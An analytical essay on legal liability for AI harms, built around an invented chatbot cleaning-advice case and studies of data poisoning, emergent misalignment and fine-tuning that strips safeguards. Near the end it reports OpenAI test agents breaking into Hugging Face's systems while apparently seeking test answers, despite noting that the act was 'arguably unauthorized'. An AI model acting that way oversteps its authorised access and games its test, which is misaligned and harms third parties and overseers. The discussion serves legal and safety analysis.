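In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The developer or modifier chooses what to reward, and there may be no outside data supplier to trace.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution works in this setting. Nautiyal first showed a small model a few examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to another made-up word, then sometimes gave it an extra reward during reinforcement learning for using the second word. Nautiyal knew which answers had earned the extra reward, and so could check whether attribution methods found them.

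The methods identified when the learning took place, but not which answers had caused it. About 40% of the answers they selected were among those with the extra reward, compared with about 9% for random selection. But a crude method that considered only how much the model was learning at each step, not what it was learning, did as well or better in two of three training runs. Within the period when the model was learning, every method was close to chance.

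Finer methods that examined individual answers gave inconsistent results. In one run, a method appeared to pick out the relevant answers, but the result did not hold when Nautiyal collected new answers from the same model. The behaviour itself also varied, with three training runs on identical settings producing models that used the planted word on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The attribution methods therefore missed a cause that retraining could detect. The experiment used one small model and an artificial behaviour, so larger models may differ. Even so, an expert witness who relied on a single attribution result from reinforcement learning would have weak evidence.

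### When no single stage is the cause

Even a perfect investigation may not find one responsible stage, because some flaws appear only when two stages combine. For example, the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned produced gibberish only if someone had planted the documents and someone later typed the trigger.

A deployer can also reintroduce a dangerous subject that the developer removed from the training data, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific passage containing the answer to a question about biological threats, the models could use it, much as the unfiltered one could.

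Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also remove a developer's safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues tested a form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. It quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The models with filtered training data kept their protection. If harm followed, the developer and whoever fine-tuned the model could both defend themselves truthfully, since the model was safe on release and the articles were harmless.

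Emergent misalignment may be a combined effect of the developer's earlier training and the modifier's fine-tuning, since the earlier training seems to partly determine what the modifier's examples will do. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened existing internal features connected with manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. When they artificially boosted one of these features in a model fine-tuned only on good advice, it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

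Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of these features in a million web pages and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on the pages themselves did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another AI model had written from the same content made up to 10% of their responses misaligned. One possible explanation is that a model learns about villains from the web and fine-tuning teaches it to act like one. The researchers could not establish that these pages had created the features, partly because the developers had not released the models' training data.

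An invented set of figures for the cleaning-product case shows why a combined effect has no single size. Suppose an investigator could train four versions of the assistant and measure how often each one called the mixture safe:

| | Neutral tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the false posts** | 1% | 2% |
| **With the false posts** | 4% | 30% |

The false posts add 3 percentage points if the modifier leaves the tone alone, and 28 if it trains the model to sound confident. The confident tone adds 1 point without the posts and 26 with them. All four figures are correct, but each factor's effect depends on whether the other is present, so no single figure is the contribution of the posts or the tone. Dividing the combined effect between them requires a rule that can't be derived from measurement alone.

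### The records an investigator needs

Most of these tests require records that the injured person does not have. The customer may have a copy of her conversation, but the neighbour has no records.

| Possible cause | Records needed | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full conversation, including any documents the user supplied | User and deployer |
| Configuration | The system prompt, filter settings and model version in use at that time | Deployer |
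| Fine-tuning | The examples, and the model before and after training | Modifier |
| Original training data | The text, the rules for filtering it, and copies of the model saved during training | Developer |
| Reinforcement learning | The answers the model generated and the reward for each | Developer or modifier |

The records also need dates. If the shop switches the filter back on after the accident without recording the old setting, the assistant will give a safe answer when tested later, as if nothing had been wrong.

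Incomplete records can make some tests impossible. Nautiyal's training logs recorded the model's answers only as digital fingerprints. A fingerprint can confirm that a text is the original but cannot be used to reconstruct it, so Nautiyal had to analyse newly generated answers instead. Developers also disclose little about their data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

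The parties with the best evidence often have the most to lose from it. A shop can easily show from its chat log that a customer asked for warnings to be left out. Showing that the model learned the false claim from the developer's training data would require access to the data and probably several expensive training runs. An inquiry that relies only on easily available evidence will therefore tend to find causes in how the model was used and miss those in how it was trained. Some legal systems respond by presuming certain facts against a party that withholds its records.

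## What each party could foresee and prevent

An investigator may find that the false forum posts, the confident tone and the missing filter all helped cause the customer's injury, and still not know who was careless. A party is at fault if it could have foreseen a risk, could have reduced it, and skipped a precaution that a reasonable party in its position would have taken. A cashier at the shop may know that chatbots give bad advice about chemicals, but he is not at fault for the assistant's answers if he has no say over the website.

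### When a party owes a precaution

Almost every precaution takes money, time or effort, so courts need a way to decide which ones a party was obliged to take. The best-known test comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 after two men from a tug had adjusted her mooring lines. She struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. The worker who looked after her had been ashore for 21 hours without a good excuse. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps.

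The judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand accepted that the worker had to go ashore at times. But the harbour was crowded with war traffic, and the owner should have expected that people working in haste might mishandle the moorings.

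In the cleaning-product case, suppose the customer's injuries cost $40,000 and the neighbour's $10,000, so L is $50,000. With the filter off, the chance of such an accident at this shop is 2% a year, which makes the expected loss $1,000 a year. The filter would catch four out of five dangerous answers and so avoid $800 of that loss. By this test, the manager was careless to switch the filter off if running it costs $300 a year in fees and lost sales, but not if it costs $2,000.

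The developer has to consider the harm across all the shops that use its model. Suppose there are 1,000 shops, and testing and correcting the model's answers about household chemicals would cost $200,000 a year and prevent 90% of accidents. That would be far too expensive for one shop. But if all 1,000 shops had their filters off, the work would prevent $900,000 of harm a year and be well worth the cost.

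Like the barge owner, the developer has to allow for other people's carelessness, so it can't assume that every shop will keep its filter on. If they all did, the expected loss would fall to $200 per shop, and correcting the model would avoid only $180,000 of harm, slightly less than the correction costs. But if one shop in ten switched its filter off, the correction would avoid $252,000 of harm and be worthwhile again.

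Real cases rarely come with such figures. *Unsettled Law* (2024) accepts the Hand formula for AI but notes that reasonable precautions are unclear for a technology with so many uses. A developer can work out the cost of testing answers about bleach, but not of testing every subject on which its model might be wrong, so it has to decide what to test first. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easy they are to detect. Toxic gas from household products would rank high on severity, and a customer who trusts the answer is unlikely to detect the error in time.

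### Comparing the product with a safer one

Liability under American product liability law often depends on the product rather than the maker's conduct. The injured person usually has to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, but the comparison is useful either way.

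In the invented figures from the previous section, the assistant with the false posts and the confident tone called the mixture safe 30% of the time. Suppose the modifier could have spent $5,000 adding careful answers about chemicals to its fine-tuning examples, and the resulting model would have sounded just as confident about mops and paint but called the mixture safe only 3% of the time. That would be a reasonable alternative design. A model that refused to discuss cleaning products would never make this mistake, but it would be of little use to a shop that sells them.

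*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that product liability, though called strict, has drifted towards negligence in cases about design and warnings. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski defend requiring plaintiffs to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, a rule they helped to draft for an influential restatement of American law. They argue that consumers' expectations cannot serve as a test on their own. That seems right for chatbots, since customers differ widely in how much they trust them. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared* criticises the rule as "a wish list from manufacturing America" and more restrictive than negligence. A customer harmed by a chatbot might agree, because she would have to show how someone could have improved a model she cannot examine.

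Comparisons with rival models can provide some of the evidence of what a developer could have prevented. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites a child-safety benchmark on which models scored from 0% to 90% for emotional grooming and manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, its later GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and GPT-5.4 fell back to 77%. Hilbert concludes that such differences reflect commercial choices, not the limits of the technology. The scores do not show what the improvement cost, but a company that had already sold a safer model would struggle to argue that a safer design was impossible.

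### The people who supplied the data

The man who misremembered his chemistry could hardly have foreseen the customer's injury, and in many American courts that can mean he owed her no duty of care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) recounts a 1928 American case in which a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted that she was in danger. Someone posting on a forum today may well know that companies train models on forums, but he cannot know whether a developer will keep his post or who will ask the model for advice.

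A publisher that sells its archive to a developer knows what the buyer wants it for, and is more like a company that supplies parts to a manufacturer. According to AI Laws, a legal blog, American law makes a parts supplier liable if the part is defective and causes harm, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building the part into a product and so made the product defective. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies this law to AI and considers factors such as each party's expertise, whether a supplier should have foreseen specific uses, and how far the supplier took part in what went wrong.

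By these standards, a publisher that sells fifty years of newspapers is probably not at fault for bad advice in one old household column, because the buyer knows old newspapers contain mistakes. A publisher would be at fault if it sold safety answers as "expert-checked" when no expert had checked them. It might also be at fault if it helped the developer choose and format examples for a home-safety assistant without looking for errors.

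A person who plants false safety advice so that models will repeat it foresees the harm because he wants it, and he could easily prevent it by stopping. The poisoning experiments showed that he may need only a few hundred documents. A developer that knows about such attacks may still have a duty to do some screening, although it cannot be expected to catch every well-disguised document.

In most cases, the developer decides whether to train on a text. A forum post has no effect on a model until a developer collects it, keeps it after filtering and trains on it, usually without asking the writer. A data supplier is most at fault when it deceives the developer about what the developer is training on, as a poisoner does by disguising his text or a publisher does by lying about its checks.

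### What developers and modifiers should do

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that the law is likely to hold developers to a higher standard than everyday users because developers are experts. It adds that following an accepted industry standard could help a developer defend itself. A careful expert would filter training data where filtering works. The experiments with biological weapons material suggested that it works best for subjects with a distinctive vocabulary, so a developer could miss some false posts about bleach without being careless.

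The developer has less excuse for not testing its model. After newspapers reported in 2023 that Pak'nSave's recipe bot had suggested mixing bleach and ammonia, no developer could reasonably claim to be surprised by this kind of mistake. Testing a model with a few hundred questions about common household products would cost very little compared with training it.

The developer should also tell its customers about the weaknesses it finds. Hacker and Holweg argue that a developer generally should not be liable for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies its model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations. A duty to disclose only known weaknesses would reward a developer for not looking, so it needs to come with a duty to test.

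A modifier should retest a changed model in the setting where people will use it. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an assistant that offers harmful advice in a sensitive conversation because its trainers left out psychological warning signs. Modifiers also have reason to test more widely, since research on emergent misalignment has found that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

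Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. They say that if it behaves well under standard test conditions, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to later changes or to how the model was applied. Whether that inference is sound depends on how thorough the tests are. In the earlier invented figures, the model with the false posts and a neutral tone gave the dangerous answer 4% of the time. A tester who asked it the question five times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no mistake, and might then blame the modifier for an error that came partly from the developer's data.

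### What deployers and users should do

The deployer decides what the model is for. Hacker and Holweg point out that the same model might write a funny birthday poem or give medical guidance, and that the second use needs much more scrutiny. A shop that sells bleach should expect customers to ask about mixing it. It should also consider who they are, since a child may not notice that an answer sounds wrong.

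Deployers sometimes blame the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app whose makers argued that the ability to produce sexual content was inherent in the third-party model they used. A Shanghai court convicted them after examining their own prompts and safety settings. The shop would have a similar problem because it removed a safeguard against false claims, even though it did not teach the model this one.

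But a small shop cannot retrain a general-purpose model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warns that small companies serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a business as the owner of a deployed system does not in itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. A deployer does control whether to use the system and for what. The shop could have set its assistant to answer every question about mixing products by telling customers to read the label.

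*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) recommends that users check claims against original sources and not treat a model as a substitute for professional expertise. The customer could have read the labels in a few seconds. If they clearly warned against mixing the products, she was careless to ignore them. But she may have thought that asking the shop was a way of checking. She had also asked for no warnings, but the assistant could have followed that request and still answered correctly by saying "no".

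Germani and Spitale accept that users who know little about how these systems work may be unable to tell whether an answer is reliable. They think this shifts more of the burden onto transparent sources, verification and better design. A professional cleaner asking the same question would owe more care than the customer, while the neighbour had no chance to check anything.

### Who knows what

Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while deployers and users know how the models are used but may never hear about the failures. Reed and colleagues add that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a related idea from earlier research, the "accountability horizon", the limit on what a company can see beyond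 the firms it contracts with.

In the cleaning-product case, the developer might know from its tests that the model gives wrong answers about household chemicals 4% of the time, but not that a shop is using it to sell bleach. The shop knows what it sells but not the model's error rate. If each is judged only by what it knew, both may seem innocent.

Often the developer and the deployer could easily have found out what they didn't know. The developer could publish its test results and ask business customers how they plan to use the model, and a shop deploying the model could ask what it gets wrong. A party that could have learned of a serious danger by sending one email cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

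Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risk information fails to reach users. Companies may keep it confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' technologies interact. Not knowing about an interaction is a better excuse than confidentiality when life is in danger, but only if somebody has tested the finished system. Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the original model on standard benchmarks and that the business adapting it test the result in context.

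Mozilla (2025) published research proposing that parties along the chain share liability where an injured person can prove fault, and that the injured person get better access to evidence and an easier burden of proof. Without that help, a fault rule would favour whichever party kept the most information to itself.

### Outputs that nobody predicted

When a model gives a customer a harmful answer that nobody at the developer specifically predicted, the defendants will describe the accident in detail to make it sound like a freak event, while the victim will describe it in general terms to make it sound foreseeable. Some legal scholars, including Yavar Bathaee, have argued that foreseeability may not work as a test for liability when even a model's makers cannot predict what it will do.

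*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses *United Novelty v. Daniels*, in which a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran from a machine to the heater, caught fire and ran back, setting off an explosion. The work was careless because of the danger of fire, even though nobody would have predicted the rat.

In October 2023, a Cruise self-driving car dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it after a collision. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the car's sensors had detected her, but the software misclassified the event and began a routine manoeuvre to pull over. The engineers may never have imagined that sequence, but injuring pedestrians is one of the main risks a self-driving car company has to prevent.

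Abungu reports that the scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch also favour asking whether the general risk or category of harm was foreseeable. He goes further for autonomous AI agents, arguing that American courts should treat physical injury from their misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable. Judges would apply this broad category when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. Juries would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote.

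His main reason is that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but prefer accuracy and scale. This argument is only partly convincing. A decision tree could not hold an open-ended conversation with the shop's customers, so it would not be a reasonable alternative design. But a company that sells a product knowing that its behaviour is hard to predict should spend more on testing and monitoring. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict a model's benefits when their lawyers will say its harms can't be predicted.

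As with moral blame, the category of harm has to be narrow enough to suggest a precaution, such as testing the model's answers about household chemicals. What is foreseeable also changes over time. A modifier who fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 could reasonably have been surprised when it began giving malicious advice on other subjects. After the research on emergent misalignment appeared in 2025, a modifier doing the same thing had published evidence of that risk.

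### Grading responsibility by intention

Hilbert, a communication scholar who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms, proposes grading responsibility by what each party intended. He argues that every AI output results from several layers of human intention.

| Layer | What people decide | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The goal that training rewards | Developer and its investors |
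| 1 | Training data, model structure and further training | Developer |
| 2 | Instructions, filters, audience and use | Deployer |
| 3 | The prompt | User |
| 4 | Watching for harm after release and correcting it | Users and operators |

A party's responsibility depends on how specifically it aimed at the harmful output and how far it could foresee that kind of harm. Hilbert compares a model to a die. Someone who makes a die that always lands on the same side has chosen the result, while someone who makes a fair die has chosen only the range of results and their probabilities. If rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the maker of the fair die chose a design in which such streaks happen, though he did not choose any particular streak. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose probabilities the developer has shaped through training.

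The comparison shows why the randomness of a model's outputs does not excuse the developer. The developer chooses a process that makes some dangerous answers more likely than others, even though it does not choose each answer. Hilbert also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny that you intend the means you take to your end. Her point helps less here because false chemical advice is an unwanted side effect, not a means to anything the developer wants. Blame for side effects usually depends on foresight and care.

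The specificity of a party's choices is a good guide to blame when the harm is deliberate. The poisoner who plants advice about two particular products aims at a particular injury and deserves more blame than a developer who overlooked his text. Specificity is a less useful guide among people who were merely careless. The customer made the most specific choice, since she named the two products, but she knew the least about the danger. The developer's choices were the least specific because they affected answers on every subject, which also meant they could hurt the most people.

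Suppose a fair die causes harm when five rolls in a row match. The risk to one person who rolls it five times is small, about 1 in 1,296, but if a million people do so, about 770 of them will get the harmful streak. Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the user. However, a warning would not protect a neighbour who never saw the die. If the maker could prevent the streaks for a few cents per die, the Hand formula would require him to do so.

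Hilbert does not mean to excuse developers. He says that training choices are often the more important cause, and that a party can be liable without intending a specific output if its decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. But in the cleaning-product case, blame depends almost entirely on this foreseeability test and little on how specific anyone's intention was. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the massive scale at which AI can cause harm is itself a reason to apply product liability to it. Scale matters for fault too. The poisoner deserves the most blame because he wanted someone to get hurt, but the developer has a duty to take the most expensive precautions because its mistakes reach the customers of every shop that uses its model.

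## When a later act relieves an earlier party

A careless developer may owe nothing if a court decides that someone else's later act was the real cause of the harm. Suppose a man asks the shop's assistant how to make a toxic gas and uses the answer to attack his neighbour. If the developer had trained its model to refuse such requests, the man might never have got the recipe, so the omission may be a but-for cause of the attack. Still, most people would say that the man, not the developer, attacked the neighbour. Lawyers call his crime an intervening act and say that it breaks the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the injury.

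### Free, informed and deliberate acts

The best-known account of this doctrine is H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze carries the flames to the trees, he caused the forest fire. But if a stranger finds the flames dying and deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

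Hart and Honoré concluded that a free, informed and deliberate act by another person usually ends the earlier party's responsibility. An act is not free if the person does it under threat or to escape danger, and not informed if they don't know what makes it harmful. The customer in the cleaning-product case mixed the products deliberately, but she did not know they would give off a gas, so her act does not relieve the shop or the developer.

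A later person's carelessness usually does not relieve an earlier party of blame, particularly if the carelessness was predictable. The shop manager chose freely to switch off the filter, but she did not mean to hurt anyone, so her choice does not relieve the developer.

The main exception covers people who had a duty to guard against the act that occurred. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English case, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The theft was free and deliberate, but the court still made the decorator pay, because keeping thieves out is the main reason for locking a door.

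Whether the exception applies depends on what the precaution was for. A developer that trains its model not to explain nerve agents is guarding against would-be murderers, so if it does the training carelessly, a murderer's free choice does not excuse it. Testing whether the model gives correct advice about bleach mainly protects customers from innocent mistakes. A developer that skipped those tests could be responsible for a customer's accidental injury but not for a deliberate poisoning.

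Sceptics have long suspected that judges first decide who ought to pay and then describe that decision as a finding about causation. The exception gives them some support, since it depends on people's duties as well as on causes. For AI, this means much of the argument about whether a user "caused" a harm is really about what the developer and the deployer should have done to stop the user.

### The argument that the user did it

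A company facing a claim over misuse could argue as follows:

1. The harm would not have happened without the user's act.
2. The user acted freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the danger.
3. Such an act relieves everyone who contributed earlier, unless they had a duty to guard against that very act.
4. Neither the developer nor the deployer had such a duty.
5. Therefore only the user is responsible.

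The argument is strongest when the user deceives the model. Suppose a man says he is writing a school safety poster and asks which cleaning products to keep apart, then uses the answer to gas his neighbour. A careful chemist would have told him the same thing, and the answer protects many honest people who ask.

Anthropic takes a similar view in its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution holds that a person who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm. A company's own document cannot settle what the company owes to a victim, but "part" seems right, because every developer knows that some users lie. Since a model usually cannot check who is typing, the constitution recommends considering everyone who might plausibly send the same message. If a user claims to be making a school poster,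 that is a good enough reason to explain which products not to mix, but not how to make a nerve agent, because one liar among thousands of honest chemists could kill a great many people.

Someone who defeats a model's safeguards acts deliberately and knows that the developer did not want him to have the answer. But developers install safeguards because they expect people like him, so the quality of the safeguards matters. A developer has a good defence if the user needed weeks of expert effort to get past them, and a weak one if he copied a trick that had been circulating online for a year.

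The argument that a user's crime relieves the company of blame is much weaker if he writes that he wants to hurt his neighbour, asks for a recipe and gets one. He is still a criminal acting freely, but refusing such requests is one of the main purposes of a safeguard. If he asks for the same information without mentioning his purpose, the strength of the argument depends on what other uses the information has and what he has said before.

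Children and people in crisis may not meet the doctrine's conditions. A ten-year-old who asks the assistant for a "magic potion" does not understand the danger. A suicidal adult may understand it, but illness or despair can make the choice less than free. Even a free choice may not relieve a company that had a duty to protect the person. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. A doctor had found no mental illness, but the House of Lords held the police responsible because their duty was to prevent that act.

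The police had much more control over their prisoner than a chatbot company has over a user. But a company that markets a companion chatbot to teenagers and has records of a user talking about suicide for weeks is closer to the police's position than a retailer whose chatbot sells cleaning supplies.

### The knife maker and the bad actor

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered deliberate misuse in its July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises its comparison with a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer is generally not liable when a criminal stabs someone, even though it presumably knows that some people will misuse its knives, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation.

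The Taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse but did not. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce as adding that the more general-purpose the AI is, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be" before liability arises.

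The comparison is less helpful for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. A knife maker loses control of a knife after selling it and never learns what the buyer intends, but the chatbot company receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. The Taskforce's exception for preventable misuse could therefore cover many cases.

A model's generality also only partly excuses its developer. The developer of a model that can answer questions on any subject cannot predict every misuse, but it can predict the notorious ones. We may have to expect less of this developer because a model with many uses may find it harder to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing honest ones. But the developer should still make some effort to prevent the model from answering requests that have hardly any innocent use.

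### When a modifier takes the developer's place

Fine-tuning a model is also a later act, though usually a well-meant one. Hacker and Holweg describe a model's output as the joint work of the original developer and whoever customised it, and the customiser's influence grows with the extent of the changes. The question is when those changes make the customiser responsible for the whole model, and whether they relieve the original developer of responsibility.

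The European Commission answered the first part by setting a threshold for computing power. Under its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a modifier becomes a provider, with a provider's duties under the AI Act, if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one third of 10²⁵ for one in the most powerful class. The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

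Hardly any fine-tuning uses close to one third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a modifier fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. Each token takes roughly the same amount of compute, so the modifier uses about one five-millionth of the original total. But fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make some models give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A company that trained the model on another 5 trillion tokens of harmless Finnish text would reach the one-third threshold, perhaps without making anyone less safe.

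A deployer can add a danger even without changing the model. Hacker and Holweg describe an assistant for factory maintenance that looks up its answers in a set of documents. If the documents are out of date, its advice could endanger workers.

Computing power is therefore a poor measure of the change in risk. But a company can calculate it in advance and know which rules will apply, whereas experts can argue for months about whether a model has become more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a computing threshold but adding a check on whether the modification introduces or increases a risk.

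The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already considers risk. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
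- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.

In the invented figures for the cleaning-product case, training the model to sound confident clearly increased the risk, raising the rate of dangerous answers from 4% to 30%. The modification would count as substantial only if the developer had not foreseen it, and a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service should expect customers to want a different tone. But the condition is awkward, because the fewer modifications a developer foresees in its risk assessment, the more likely modifiers are to count as manufacturers.

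The directive also gives modifiers a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that they did not change. This works for someone who fitted new brakes to a car whose original steering is defective. But fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a model, so a modifier would struggle to identify an unchanged part, even if the false claim about the products came entirely from the original training.

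Hacker and Holweg want a single test for both laws, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. That would be simpler for companies, but the test would need to measure risk. If the Commission's one-third rule decided both questions, the modifier with the 6,000 examples would escape both sets of duties.

A modifier that becomes a manufacturer does not necessarily relieve the original manufacturer of responsibility. In the cleaning-product case, the developer released a model that already repeated a false claim, and the modifier made the mistake more frequent and more convincing. Both contributed to the defect, so both are responsible. The modifier alone should be responsible if the original model was safe, the developer gave proper warnings, and the modifier deliberately trained the model to drop its safeguards. Even then,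 a developer that ran the fine-tuning on its own computers might have been able to inspect the examples and test the result.

### Releasing a model's weights

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After release, the developer can't refuse a request or withdraw or correct the copies on other people's computers, and anyone with modest skill can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The comparison with a knife maker fits better in this case, because the developer has given up control. Someone who removes the safeguards to commit a crime also acts freely and deliberately, perhaps twice, first in removing them and then in committing the crime.

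However, the developer chose to give up that control. Releasing the model can still be careless, because the developer can foresee that some people will remove the safeguards and can decide not to publish. We should therefore weigh the dangers of the model without its refusals against its benefits in that state. If the unprotected model can do little more than a library, the criminal's act should normally relieve the developer. If it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the danger would be serious enough for the Taskforce's exception for obviously dangerous AI to apply.

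Developers can also choose safeguards that are harder to remove. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on text about biological threats. If a developer could use such a method at a reasonable cost, it can less convincingly argue that no safeguard added before release would have survived a determined user.

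### When the model acts on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a long task with little supervision. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and that they appeared to be looking for the answers to the test. No user or anyone at OpenAI had asked for a break-in. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

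OpenAI had nevertheless created the conditions for it, as developer, deployer and user at once. The company trained the models, chose a test that required them to find and exploit software flaws, switched off the filters that protect its public products, and built the isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in a third company's software also helped the agents.

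The agents' conduct looks in some ways like an intervening act. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". A human employee who wrote that and carried on would have made an informed choice. But a model is not a legal person and cannot pay, so if its actions relieved its developer of liability, the victim would have nobody to sue.

The Taskforce avoids that result. According to Freshfields, it acknowledges that autonomous acts are closer to human decisions than other product failures are. But it considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is and how closely someone was, or should have been, supervising it. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* applies this reasoning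 to the Hugging Face incident and doubts that judges would accept "the AI did it" as a defence.

Earlier incidents in the tests weaken the defence OpenAI could offer, that nobody had seen an intrusion like this before and that the agents used software flaws nobody knew about. In late May, an internal team saw agents getting forbidden access to the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused a system outage, and OpenAI's security team blocked some of their routes before the company resumed the tests. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the earlier activity. This resembles the case of the ferry company whose staff never passed on reports of open bow doors. An organisation that could have put together what its staff knew has a poor excuse for not doing so.

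The agents' persistence was also partly predictable. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the agents' behaviour. A company that rewards a model for getting round obstacles and then gives it tasks that may be impossible has some reason to expect the model to try something forbidden.

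The technology policy site Techdirt compares this with a similar incident at Anthropic. In some of Anthropic's tests, the models were told that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Even a human in that position would not have broken the chain of causation, because the developer had misinformed him about what he was doing.

American hacking law may not apply to either company, because it requires intentional access. In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered Amazon's complaint against Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for its users. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and, as Techdirt explains, treated the user as the person who gains access. It is unclear how that reasoning applies to a test in which no user asked for access. A company in Hugging Face's position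 would more naturally sue for negligence, which does not require intent.

Such a claimant might not have to explain what went on inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if an autonomous car ran a red light, a court could infer fault from the circumstances. This inference is harder for an unfamiliar kind of accident, but it should become easier as such accidents recur. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* likewise says that if break-ins by agents become more frequent, companies will find it harder to claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

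Some organisations may be liable even if they were careful. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI under English law, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who committed the wrong. But a hospital cannot pass on its duty to treat its patients safely to anyone else. The Taskforce thinks the hospital would probably have to pay if an AI injured a patient, even if it had not been negligent in using the AI.

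### The Florida State University shooting

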